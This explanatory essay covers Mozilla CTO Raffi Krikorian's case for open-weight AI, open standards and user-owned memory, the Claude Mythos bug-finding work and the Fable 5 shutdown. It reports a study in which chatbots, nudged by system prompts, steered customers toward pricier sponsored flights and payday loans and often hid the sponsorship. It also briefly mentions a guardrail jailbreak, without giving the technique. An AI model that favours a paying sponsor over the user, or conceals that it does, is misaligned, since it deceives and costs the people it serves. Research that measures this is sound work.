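# Raffi Krikorian's case for open technology and open-weight AI

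## 2025 to early 2026: Krikorian joins Mozilla and argues for owning AI instead of renting it

Raffi Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser. Since taking the post on 29 September 2025, he has argued that people, companies and governments should own the AI systems they depend on, and that most of them now rent those systems from a few companies. He wants AI models that anyone can download, shared technical standards, and software that makes it easy to switch suppliers. He has made this case in essays, a newsletter, conference talks and many interviews, and some versions are more careful than others.

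Before Mozilla, Krikorian ran platform engineering at Twitter, led the Uber unit that launched the first fleet of self-driving cars to carry passengers, and served as the first chief technology officer of the US Democratic National Committee. He then became chief technology officer of Emerson Collective, a philanthropic and investment organisation. He had sat on the Mozilla Foundation's board since 2023 when Mozilla gave him a new job covering all of its organisations, from the company that makes Firefox to Mozilla.ai, a younger firm that builds tools for AI developers. On his appointment, he said that critiques of how companies build AI were not enough and that "we need real, working alternatives."

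### Open weights and open source

The model behind a chatbot is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file private, and customers use the model through an API, an interface that sends their requests to the developer's or a partner's computers and returns the answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file so that anyone can download, run and adapt it. Software called a harness surrounds either kind of model and controls what it can see, remember and do. Krikorian describes it as a loop in which the harness sends the model a question, acts on the answer, and repeats this until the task is finished. He later argued that much of the power in AI is moving to the harness.

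"Open source AI" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though Krikorian often uses the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source software, asks for enough code and information about the training data to let others study a model and rebuild it. When he flies, Krikorian runs a model on his laptop from Qwen, an open-weight family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. If the model kept recommending a particular brand of running shoe, he could ask it the same question ten thousand times, count the answers, and train the habit away. But because Alibaba has not published the training text, he could not search it for a marketing campaign that might have caused the habit, or rebuild the model. In an early 2026 interview with Turing Post, an AI newsletter, he named the Allen Institute for AI and ETH Zurich as groups trying to work out what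 "really open models look like."

### The landlord argument

Krikorian set out his position in *Owners, not renters*, an essay published on 8 January 2026. He begins with the browser, which engineers call a "user agent" because it acts for the person using it. It can block advertisements and protect privacy whether or not website owners like it. He thinks AI systems are becoming the next intermediary, and calls them "Layer 8" because engineers traditionally divide a network into seven layers. He expects these systems to filter people's information and negotiate on their behalf, and he asks whose interests they will serve.

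Krikorian argues that a rented assistant will side with the company that rents it out, because that company has to make money and decides how the assistant chooses among answers. In *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness* (2026), he told Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, that AI providers were already repeating the pattern of social media by designing models to keep people engaged. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) raised the same worry that winter, asking whether a political party might one day pay to tilt a chatbot's answers.

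A divided loyalty would matter less if users could see it at work. Krikorian raised this later in January at DLD, a technology conference in Munich, when Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, asked him how trusting a chatbot differed from trusting Google. According to MediaPost's *Are We Building AI's Future on Rented Ground?*, he replied that a page of ten blue links at least showed the user some alternatives and marked which results were advertisements. "Ten blue links gave us a window," he said. "AI hides the room entirely." Google never published its full ranking method, so users could see the alternatives more than the reasoning behind the ranking. Still, seeing alternatives seems to matter a good deal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of the titles in a large book catalogue as sponsored,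 then had 2,012 people choose a book. Of those using a search engine that gave sponsored titles better placement, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Adding a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference.

Companies that rent AI also find it hard to switch providers, and the model they rent can change while they are using it. In an interview for CXOTalk's *Mozilla CTO*, Krikorian recalled developers whose products always called the newest version of ChatGPT and so behaved differently the day OpenAI changed it. He conceded that specifying a fixed version would have solved part of the problem. He also cited a survey by the software company Zapier, in which about 85% of businesses believed they could switch AI provider but only about 30% managed it when they tried. Zapier sells software that connects rival services, so it has an interest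 in the subject.

Krikorian concludes that a provider's promises are not enough and that the user's control has to be part of the design. His model is Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Only the phones at either end of a conversation hold the keys, so Signal cannot read the messages its servers pass along and has none to hand over if the police demand them. Krikorian wants AI to protect his data in the same way, "by architecture, not legal handshakes". A model running on the user's own machine comes close, because the user's questions stay on that machine.

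The comparison with Signal holds for secrecy but is weaker for quality. Signal only has to deliver messages without anyone else reading them, while an AI assistant also has to give good advice, which privacy doesn't guarantee. People who own their AI also take on the maintenance a provider would otherwise do. Krikorian, who worked in Democratic politics, himself said that many political email hacks succeeded because people ran their own servers instead of using the big platforms' better-defended ones.

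He also uses Signal to make a more modest case, that an open alternative in AI could discipline the market without winning it. Most people use other messaging services, but Signal pushed larger ones towards encryption, and WhatsApp adopted Signal's protocol. His larger hope is that if companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, each person will have one working for them. "I don't want seven AGIs," he told Hendrix. "I want seven billion AGIs." He added that the definition of AGI is hazy and that he cannot say for sure the field is heading there.

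### The sponsored-flight experiment

Krikorian has cited an academic study in at least three interviews as evidence that rented assistants serve their providers. He credited it to Princeton and the University of Washington in interviews with Hendrix and CXOTalk, but told the newsletter Artifacts, in *Open it up*, that he believed it came from the University of Maryland. The study that fits his description is *Ads in AI Chatbots?* by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who all work at Princeton or the University of Washington, so the Maryland credit is a mistake.

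Wu and colleagues simulated a flight-booking service. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the customer's messages, to suggest but not require that the model favour airlines that paid the company a commission. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model could choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's bias toward a particular airline would not distort the results.

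Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight. The models often brought up a sponsored one anyway, and when they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues also had models advise a customer in financial trouble, using a prompt that encouraged them to promote payday lenders when this would help the customer. Every model tested except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the loans at least 60% of the time. The developers have since released newer models, so the individual scores are dated.

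Krikorian draws a darker conclusion from one result than the data support. The models recommended the sponsored flight to apparently well-off customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time, and he described this to CXOTalk as sizing up customers to extract as many dollars as possible. Wu and colleagues tested what was driving the choice by giving the models exact figures for the customer's wealth and the company's commission. They then fitted this equation:

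$$\text{log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight} = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s$$

Here $c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and the ordinary flight, $w$ is the customer's wealth and $r$ is the commission rate. $\alpha$ is the baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, $\beta$ measures how much the customer's loss affects the choice, and $\gamma$ measures how much the company's gain does. The same extra cost is a smaller share of a richer customer's wealth, so a model that gives weight to the customer's loss will recommend the expensive flight to rich people more often. Most models responded to the customer's loss, but their response to the commission was less consistent. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the lowest baselines, and its choices depended on the customer's loss ($\beta$ = 2.57) and hardly at all on the commission ($\gamma$ = 0.01). Almost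 all the models had a moderate to high baseline. The results look like a general willingness to push the sponsor's product, tempered in most models by some regard for what the customer can afford, rather than price-gouging.

Krikorian told Artifacts that to get AI that works for him, he needs to be able to inspect it and run it, and that open source is the fastest way to do that. The bigger difficulty for his argument is that the open-weight models in the experiment behaved no better than the closed ones. Qwen 3 Next recommended the expensive flight 70% of the time. In the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, all open-weight, the larger models treated customers worse than the smaller ones did. With reasoning switched on, Qwen 3 Next and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick mentioned the sponsored alternative more often to poorer customers than to richer ones when customers asked for a specific flight.

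Wu and colleagues had put the sponsorship in the prompt. An unnamed reader commented more generally under the Artifacts interview that a sponsored link is almost never in the weights. It comes in through the system prompt, the step that fetches documents for the model, or the software that ranks them, and a company that publishes its weights publishes none of those. Firefox is therefore a poor comparison, since its published source code is the whole browser. A replication also suggests that the sponsorship effect depends on the prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a user instruction of about thirty tokens (word fragments) removed the sponsored-recommendation effect on every one. The harmful product was an exception, since a customer in trouble has no obvious table to request.

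Wu and colleagues also did not examine any advertising product in use, although Krikorian described the study to Artifacts as though popular chatbots were already showing sponsored links. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) did question live services, collecting 1,536 answers. ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini, and the recommended products often changed when the researchers asked again. These results support Krikorian's complaint about the single confident answer, but they don't show that anyone paid for the recommendations.

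Krikorian's narrower version of the claim holds up. He told CXOTalk that a system he runs himself may carry someone else's biases, but it does not make a network call to find out which product is on promotion. He is right, because he controls the prompt, the retrieval and the harness. A developer who rents a closed model through an API controls most of those too. Having the weights adds assurance that no provider has added instructions before the developer's own or replaced the model without notice. If someone trained a sponsor's preferences into the model, the owner of the weights could measure the bias but would need the training data to trace it.

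### Open standards and the missing stack

Krikorian looks to the 1990s to explain why the connections between a system's parts matter too. AOL and CompuServe sold closed services with their own content and rules. The web ran on HTML, a format for writing pages, and HTTP, a procedure browsers use to request pages from servers. Anyone could use these public standards without AOL's permission. In Krikorian's telling, the open web eventually overtook the closed services because it was flexible and so many people were building on it.

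He sees the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as the equivalent of HTTP for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Anthropic created the protocol and, he told Hendrix, has since donated it. HTTP delivers pages laid out for people to read, while MCP gives an AI system the information directly, along with tools it can use. A newspaper could offer subscribers an MCP connection so that their assistants could read its articles on terms the newspaper sets. An agent could also use MCP to change a drawing in a design program, or to hire a person to collect a parcel through a service called HumanAPI. Krikorian finds the last case both interesting and terrifying, and says nobody has settled who is responsible when an agent asks a person to do something improper.

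A common protocol helps small suppliers because any assistant that follows it can use the same services as ChatGPT, but it doesn't determine whom the assistant works for. HTTP carries advertisements, and so does MCP. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies MCP servers that deliver them. The interviewer for Turing Post raised a related objection. She said that Firefox had cut Internet Explorer's market share to 55% and Google's Chrome had then cut Firefox's to 5%, and asked what would stop AI from consolidating again. Krikorian answered that Google had to release an open source browser and keep to web standards, which was the victory Mozilla wanted. This is a fair account of browsers, but it leaves out a lot about power on the internet. Krikorian concedes in his January essay that social networks and mobile platforms became walled gardens while the standards beneath them stayed open.

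Standards also need usable software on top of them. Krikorian often says that AI lacks a "LAMP stack". LAMP stands for four free programs that together could run a website: the Linux operating system, the Apache web server, the MySQL database and the PHP programming language. He says in *Owners, not renters* that the combination won because it became easier to use than the commercial alternatives. His AI version has four layers: computing hardware, models, data and developer tools. Open projects exist in every layer, but fitting them together on a company's own servers can take an engineer a weekend or a week. With OpenAI, a developer gets the hardware, model, hosting and guardrails (checks that block harmful use) through a single API call.

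Krikorian acknowledges that open source AI is far behind. He told Turing Post that he could not honestly advise a company still working out its product to start with it, and that he uses OpenAI's API for his own weekend prototypes. He suggests that such a company install a thin layer of software from the beginning, such as Mozilla.ai's any-llm, which sends requests to whichever model the developer picks, so that the company can switch models later. Eventually, he wants someone to bundle a sensible set of AI components that install in one go, as Ubuntu did for Linux. Mozilla was still working on such a bundle when he spoke to CXOTalk in 2026.

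In one respect, the comparison with LAMP makes the plan look stronger than it is. LAMP's programs ran on cheap computers, and because their source code was public, other programmers could continue the work if the original ones stopped. Krikorian calls hardware the "choke point" of AI, and he says Mozilla cannot afford to compete in building models. An open AI stack therefore depends on wealthy companies continuing to publish their weights. If Alibaba stopped, Qwen's users could keep and adapt the last version they had downloaded, but they could not use Alibaba's training recipe to make the next one.

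### Who holds the memory

Krikorian told Artifacts that people overlook agent memory, the record of a user's history and preferences that an AI system uses in later sessions. He gave the example of someone who uses ChatGPT for a week, then switches to Claude and finds they are "talking to an amnesiac."

After a year instead of a week, the user has told ChatGPT about a food allergy, the children's school timetable, a half-written business plan and how they like their letters to sound. OpenAI stores that record, and the software around the model feeds it the relevant parts when the user asks a question. Claude may be just as capable, but Anthropic has none of the record, so Claude may suggest a dinner the user is allergic to. The user can download old conversations from ChatGPT and give Claude the parts that matter, but that is a one-time copy, and each company then builds up its own partial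 history. Switching therefore means losing more the longer people stay, even if a rival's model is better or cheaper. Krikorian writes on his website that leverage belongs to whoever "holds your history."

Krikorian told Turing Post that he would reverse this arrangement, so that users keep their own context, carry it from one provider to another, and show each provider only what a given task requires. A travel assistant would see a user's calendar and allergy but not their business plan. He offered this as a direction for work, without a finished design, and admitted he did not know how to win against companies that can connect a person's whole phone at the press of a button. Even with a well-designed memory store, a provider that has seen the calendar can keep a copy unless the model runs on the user's own machine.

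Memory of this sort is stored outside the model, so publishing a model's weights doesn't help users move it to another provider. A common format that providers agreed to read would help more, and it would benefit people who rent closed models as much as people who run their own.

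## Spring 2026: a model that finds software flaws and a model withdrawn by government order

In April 2026, three months after Krikorian published *Owners, not renters*, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in important software for decades. The company said it would not release the model to the public, so most people could not even rent access to it. Selected organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Mozilla's Firefox team was also able to use the model.

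### What Mythos found in Firefox

The Firefox team had begun in February with Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could pay to use, and fixed 22 security bugs as a result. Mythos Preview found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150, in April. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 of these were high severity, meaning ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them, 80 were moderate and 11 were low. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs from all sources that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

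Mozilla's engineers had tried using older models to find weaknesses in code, but the models raised too many false alarms. For the new work, they built a harness to test each suspected bug. It directs the model to one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and instructs it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. The harness then runs the test, so the engineers can discard suspected bugs that can't be reproduced. Many copies of the harness ran at once on temporary virtual machines. People still had to remove duplicates, judge how serious each bug was, write and review the patches, and manage the releases. More than 100 people contributed code.

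Firefox runs the code from each website inside a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the machine. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer, so the 271 bugs shouldn't be counted as 271 working attacks. Mozilla doesn't normally build attacks to find out which bugs are usable. The speed of discovery was new, but Mozilla said, in a passage quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen.

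The result offers evidence both for and against Krikorian's argument about ownership. Mozilla owned the harness and could switch models at any time, much as he advises companies to do. It found dozens of the bugs it fixed in April by running other models through the same system. But the largest number came from a closed model, which Mozilla could use only because Anthropic had given it access.

### Two kinds of scarcity

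Krikorian wrote about Mythos in *The New York Times* on 15 April. In *It's the End of the Internet as We Know It* (2026), he argues that the internet used to be safe enough because writing software and finding bugs were both hard. Few people wrote software, and most of them were careful. The worst bugs could stay hidden for decades. AI has now made writing software easy, and he expects it to make finding bugs easy for attackers too. A shop owner can describe an inventory system and have AI build it, without anyone checking whether it exposes her customers' data.

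He worries just as much about the experienced volunteers who maintain the free software that large companies build on. One of his examples is FFmpeg, which delivers much of the video people stream. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of its code that other automated tools had gone over five million times without finding it. Another is OpenBSD, a donation-funded operating system that runs firewalls, where Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw. Both projects say they have fixed the flaws. In Firefox, Anthropic's previous model turned a known bug into a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded nearly every time.

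Krikorian wants companies that ship open source code in their products to help pay for its upkeep, and AI companies to contribute engineers and security staff as well as money. He wants the maintainers of essential projects to have Mythos and tools like it, and says the organisations that look after open source already know who these people are. For new programmers such as the shop owner, he wants security checks built into the AI tools that write their code, at no extra charge.

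He credits Anthropic with pledging $4 million to open source security organisations, which he says is more than anyone else in the industry has done. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* breaks the pledge down into $2.5 million for two security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos. The credits pay for finding bugs, but Mozilla's experience suggests that much of the work comes afterwards, when people have to fix them.

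The essay draws too sharp a line between the big companies with access and the open source world without it. The Linux Foundation was a partner from the beginning. Krikorian also leaves out that Firefox, which he presents as one of the projects Mythos exposed, itself benefited from restricted access, as Mozilla announced later in April.

### The case for a restricted release

Anthropic defended the restriction as a head start for defenders. The same model that helps Mozilla find a bug would help a criminal find it, and the criminal needs only one unfixed bug. Even after a fix ships, users remain exposed until they install it. For this reason, Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, even though Firefox's code is public.

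Some of the best evidence for giving defenders a head start comes from Krikorian. By late May, he wrote in a later essay, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open source projects, which had patched 97 of them, or about 6%. Many of the reports must have been recent, so the share would have risen with time. Still, if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, attackers could have looked for the same flaws while volunteers worked through the backlog. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, judged that the technology favours defenders if they can patch quickly and get the patches to users. Many volunteer projects lack the staff that Mozilla has to do that.

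Krikorian cites an estimate from Anthropic's researchers that other laboratories were six to 18 months from building something comparable, so any head start would be temporary. Maintainers who spend those months without the tool may be no better prepared when attackers get one. In April he asked for a longer list of trusted defenders and more money for repairs, which was close to Anthropic's own policy. He did not ask Anthropic to publish the weights.

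In June he went further, writing that openness had consistently favoured defenders because they outnumber attackers and coordinate better. This is hard to reconcile with his April description of a lone programmer patching critical code in his spare time.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong guardrails against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of Glasswing partners could use it. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either version.

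The order began with a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its guardrails. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. At 5:21pm, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get government approval before offering the models to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

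Officials said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no technical finding to counter it.

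The jailbreak may not have been the whole reason. Herrera and Nolan describe months of hostility between Anthropic and the administration, which had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a dispute over military use. They also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had been giving Mythos to more organisations, including one that officials suspected of ties to China.

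According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a group of US organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Customers were now renting a slightly different product, because Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before and passed them to an older model.

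### Krikorian's response to the order

Within days of the shutdown, Krikorian published his first essay on it, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, in Transformer, an online publication about AI. He says he is inclined to believe officials who regard the models' capabilities as a real threat. But he objects that the government had no published threshold for acting, gave no public reasons, and offered no independent review or way to contest the decision. He concludes that the "switch" needed governing, not the model.

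The evidence supports him here. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models and said it was not creating a mandatory licence. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers that were not designed for publicly available AI systems. Anthropic wanted much the same remedy as Krikorian. It supports letting the government block unsafe deployments, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

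Anthropic said other public models shared the weakness, while David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said Anthropic had refused to patch it. Both statements can be true, although Krikorian writes that they cannot. A company that thought a jailbreak was trivial might well have refused to fix it within 90 minutes.

He also argues that the order achieved little because similar capabilities were already available elsewhere. In a simulated cyberattack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and the test did not include the newer Mythos 5. He adds that two Chinese companies released comparable open-weight models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, around the week of the ban, but he gives no test results for them and concedes that none of this proves they match Mythos.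 The Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (2026) quotes Schneier's estimate in *The Guardian* that open models were less than a year behind. A ban on one company's model could still gain several months, and Krikorian grants that extra time has some value.

His second essay, *AI Shouldn't Require a Permission Slip*, appeared in *The Wall Street Journal* on 27 July. He divides the market into a narrow frontier, where American closed models are the best in the world, and the much larger body of everyday work, such as routine coding. In a passage quoted in Simple Model's *Turning Off AI Has Consequences*, he concedes that renting by permission is "a fine way to buy excellence" but calls it wildly inappropriate for ordinary uses. On his website he says ordinary uses make up ninety percent of the work. He also writes there that the best AI had an off switch "for one day in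 June", though the interruption lasted much longer.

The division does not fit well with his April essay. Finding hidden flaws in FFmpeg or OpenBSD is frontier work, so the volunteers he most wants to protect would still need someone's permission to use the best tool.

### Dependence and recall

The shutdown strengthens Krikorian's case against renting AI by adding a danger different from the one in his January essay. The essay warned about providers whose interests differ from their customers'. In June, Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers but could not, and neither a promise from the company nor a different business model would have kept Fable 5 running that night. Customers outside the United States had more reason to worry, because the order was aimed at foreigners and the first organisations to regain access were American.

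The withdrawal probably did less practical damage than people feared. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, hardly long enough to build much around it, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. A company whose software let it switch models could have moved to one of those, or to a rival's closed model, without owning any weights. Owning weights would matter more if a government cut off every model from a supplier, or every American model at once.

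A company running Kimi on its own computers would have been safe from the order, because nobody else could have switched off its copy. But nobody else could switch it off even if researchers discovered that the model was far more dangerous than its developer had believed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later made this a central objection to open weights. The June order is a poor test of that objection, because according to Anthropic's evidence the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. If Amazon had found a way to unlock everything Mythos 5 could do, the power to withdraw the model within hours would have been valuable, however badly the government had used it in June.

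The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* expects such interventions to become more frequent as AI grows more powerful, and suggests that governments might also forbid companies to fully automate AI development. Krikorian's safeguards would make those decisions fairer, but a published threshold and a right of appeal help only if someone can still enforce the decision. His division of the market, with recallable models at the frontier and owned models for everything else, avoids this problem as long as the owned models are not dangerous enough to need recalling. That condition was already failing if the Chinese models he cited in June were comparable to Mythos. If they were not, the order had gained more time than he acknowledged.

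## July to September 2026: Mozilla's evidence that open models can compete

Krikorian's division of the market, with closed models at the frontier and owned models for everything else, works only if open-weight models are good and cheap enough for everyday use. His main evidence is Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published on 14 July and updated in September. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026) lists the report's sources as a developer survey, the Linux Foundation, public filings and traffic figures from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models. By "open", Mozilla usually means that anyone can download the weights. None of the sixteen prominent open releases it examined came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

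### How far open models trail

Mozilla announced in July that the performance gap between open models and the best closed models had "narrowed to just 3%". The figure comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The gap was 8.04% in January 2024, closed almost completely in February 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and reopened to 3.3% by March 2026, according to IT之家's *Mozilla发布2026开源AI报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the first edition of Mozilla's report. On 31 July, Krikorian wrote in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that the gap had narrowed sharply over the past year. On the Chatbot Arena measure, however, it had grown since early 2025.

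The September edition uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. On 1 September, closed models held the top four places and open models the next four. The best open model was three points behind the leader and two behind Anthropic's Fable 5. These gaps are in index points, so they can't be compared with the 3.3% from Chatbot Arena.

The research group Epoch AI measures the gap in time instead, and estimates that open models reach a given level about four months after closed ones. Mozilla got a similar figure, 4.4 months, from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The evaluator METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, that length has been doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx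 1.74$ times as long as open models can. Mozilla concludes that for tasks under eight hours, "either model does the job". This is too generous, since a model at its limit on this measure still fails half the time.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, ranked first for building websites. On a test of command-line work, it scored 88.3 and OpenAI's Sol scored 88.8. But on expert-graded professional work, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, so graders would be expected to prefer its answer about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. That result would matter more than three points on an index to a law firm that wants a model to search its case files. The companies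 that make the models ran most of the task-specific tests themselves.

Open models had not caught up by the end of the autumn. On 30 November, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, published its own review, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026). A summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* puts the lag at two to five months. This lag is measured against models on general sale, so it excludes restricted ones such as Mythos 5.

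### What the price claims compare

Krikorian and Mozilla use several price figures that sound alike but measure different things.

| Claim | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 60% of the price | The best open model and the highest-scoring closed model, by list price, in September 2026 (Mozilla) |
| 30% of the price | An open model and Fable 5, which scored two points higher (Mozilla) |
| A sixth of the cost | Open and closed models in general, at what he considers matching performance (Krikorian) |
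| A 50-fold fall | The cheapest model of about GPT-4's quality in late 2022, at $20 per million tokens, and in December 2025, at $0.40 (IT之家) |
| A tenth of the cost | Open models and the closed frontier in November 2026 (AIAIAI.FYI) |

Krikorian told Artifacts that open models are on average "around 50 times cheaper" than closed ones. He seems to have confused a fall in cost over time with the current price difference between open and closed models. The Open Source Initiative may have made a similar mistake in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which credits Mozilla with finding that the cost of running open models fell "between six and fifty fold" in three years. That range appears to combine two separate claims.

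On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first increase Mozilla recorded for an open model. Because DeepSeek's weights are published, another company can host the same model and charge less, an option that Anthropic's or OpenAI's customers would lack.

A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill either. Krikorian told Hendrix that the price had fallen, as he expected, but people were using far more tokens. He was spending about $1,500 a month on a personal agent that reads his calendar and logs his meals.

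### A third of the work and four percent of the money

Krikorian's favourite finding is that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. He argues that closed companies earn more through lock-in, by making their products hard to leave.

The "third" is a share of the traffic on OpenRouter, as he explained to Artifacts. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly, companies that buy straight from OpenAI or Anthropic, and models that people run on their own machines, so the true worldwide share could be higher or lower. The figure may have been out of date even for OpenRouter. Shah (2025) reported in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* that closed models had about 70% of the use in a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most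 tokens on OpenRouter were open.

If both of Krikorian's shares describe the same traffic, they show how much an open model earns per token compared with a closed one:

$$\frac{0.04/0.33}{0.96/0.67} \approx \frac{1}{12}$$

The Open Source Initiative cites a different usage figure from Mozilla's report, 20% of tokens, with the same 4% of revenue. The calculation then gives exactly one sixth, the price difference Krikorian advertises. If open models cost a sixth as much as closed ones and handle a fifth of the tokens, they will account for 4% of revenue even if every customer is free to leave.

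OpenRouter is a poor place to test whether lock-in explains why so many people keep paying the higher price, because its customers can switch models by changing a name in their requests. Most of those who pay more there have presumably decided that the closed model is worth it. Open models are cheap partly because rival companies can host the same weights, which pushes the price towards the cost of running them. This is good for customers but leaves the developers of open models with less money to train the next ones.

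### When owning the hardware pays

Krikorian told Artifacts that above a certain volume, buying hardware becomes cheaper than paying a provider. He guessed that the threshold was 10 million or perhaps 100 million tokens a month. Suppose a company buys a machine for $10,000, uses it for 36 months and spends $50 a month on power. It breaks even when its monthly use, in millions of tokens, reaches

$$T = \frac{10{,}000/36 + 50}{p} \approx \frac{328}{p}$$

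where $p$ is the price per million tokens of the service it replaces. If that service costs $10 per million, the answer is 33 million tokens, well within Krikorian's range. If the company would otherwise use a cheap hosted open model at $0.50, the answer is 656 million. The machine would have to process about 250 tokens every second, day and night.

A company that uses 33 million tokens a month could therefore cut its bill from $328 to about $16 by switching to the hosted open model, while buying the machine would save it nothing. The calculation also leaves out labour. Five hours of an engineer's time each month at $100 an hour would raise the first threshold from 33 million tokens to 83 million.

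Subscriptions further weaken the case for owning hardware. One of Krikorian's engineers calculated that the usage included in a $200 monthly subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could cost $6,000 or more through the API. For someone who uses it that heavily, the subscription is cheaper than the $328 machine. Krikorian regards these prices as a temporary subsidy, like the cheap rides Uber once offered, and expects them to rise when the AI companies go public.

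Few companies could run Kimi K3, the model that nearly matches the closed leaders. It needs at least eight machines with eight graphics processors (GPUs) each, according to NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*. Mozilla found that the best model a single server can run scores ten points below the top of the index, and the best for a single GPU scores 23 points below. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, made a similar objection to one of Krikorian's interviews. He pointed out that an open model from the Canadian company Cohere needs hardware that costs $45,000 to buy or $6 an hour to rent.

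Many tasks don't need one of the most capable models. Krikorian gives the example of an accounting team that could run a small model on its MacBooks, and he compares using a frontier model for such work to driving a Ferrari to the supermarket. Privacy or protection from a shutdown might also justify buying a machine to run models locally, even if it saves no money.

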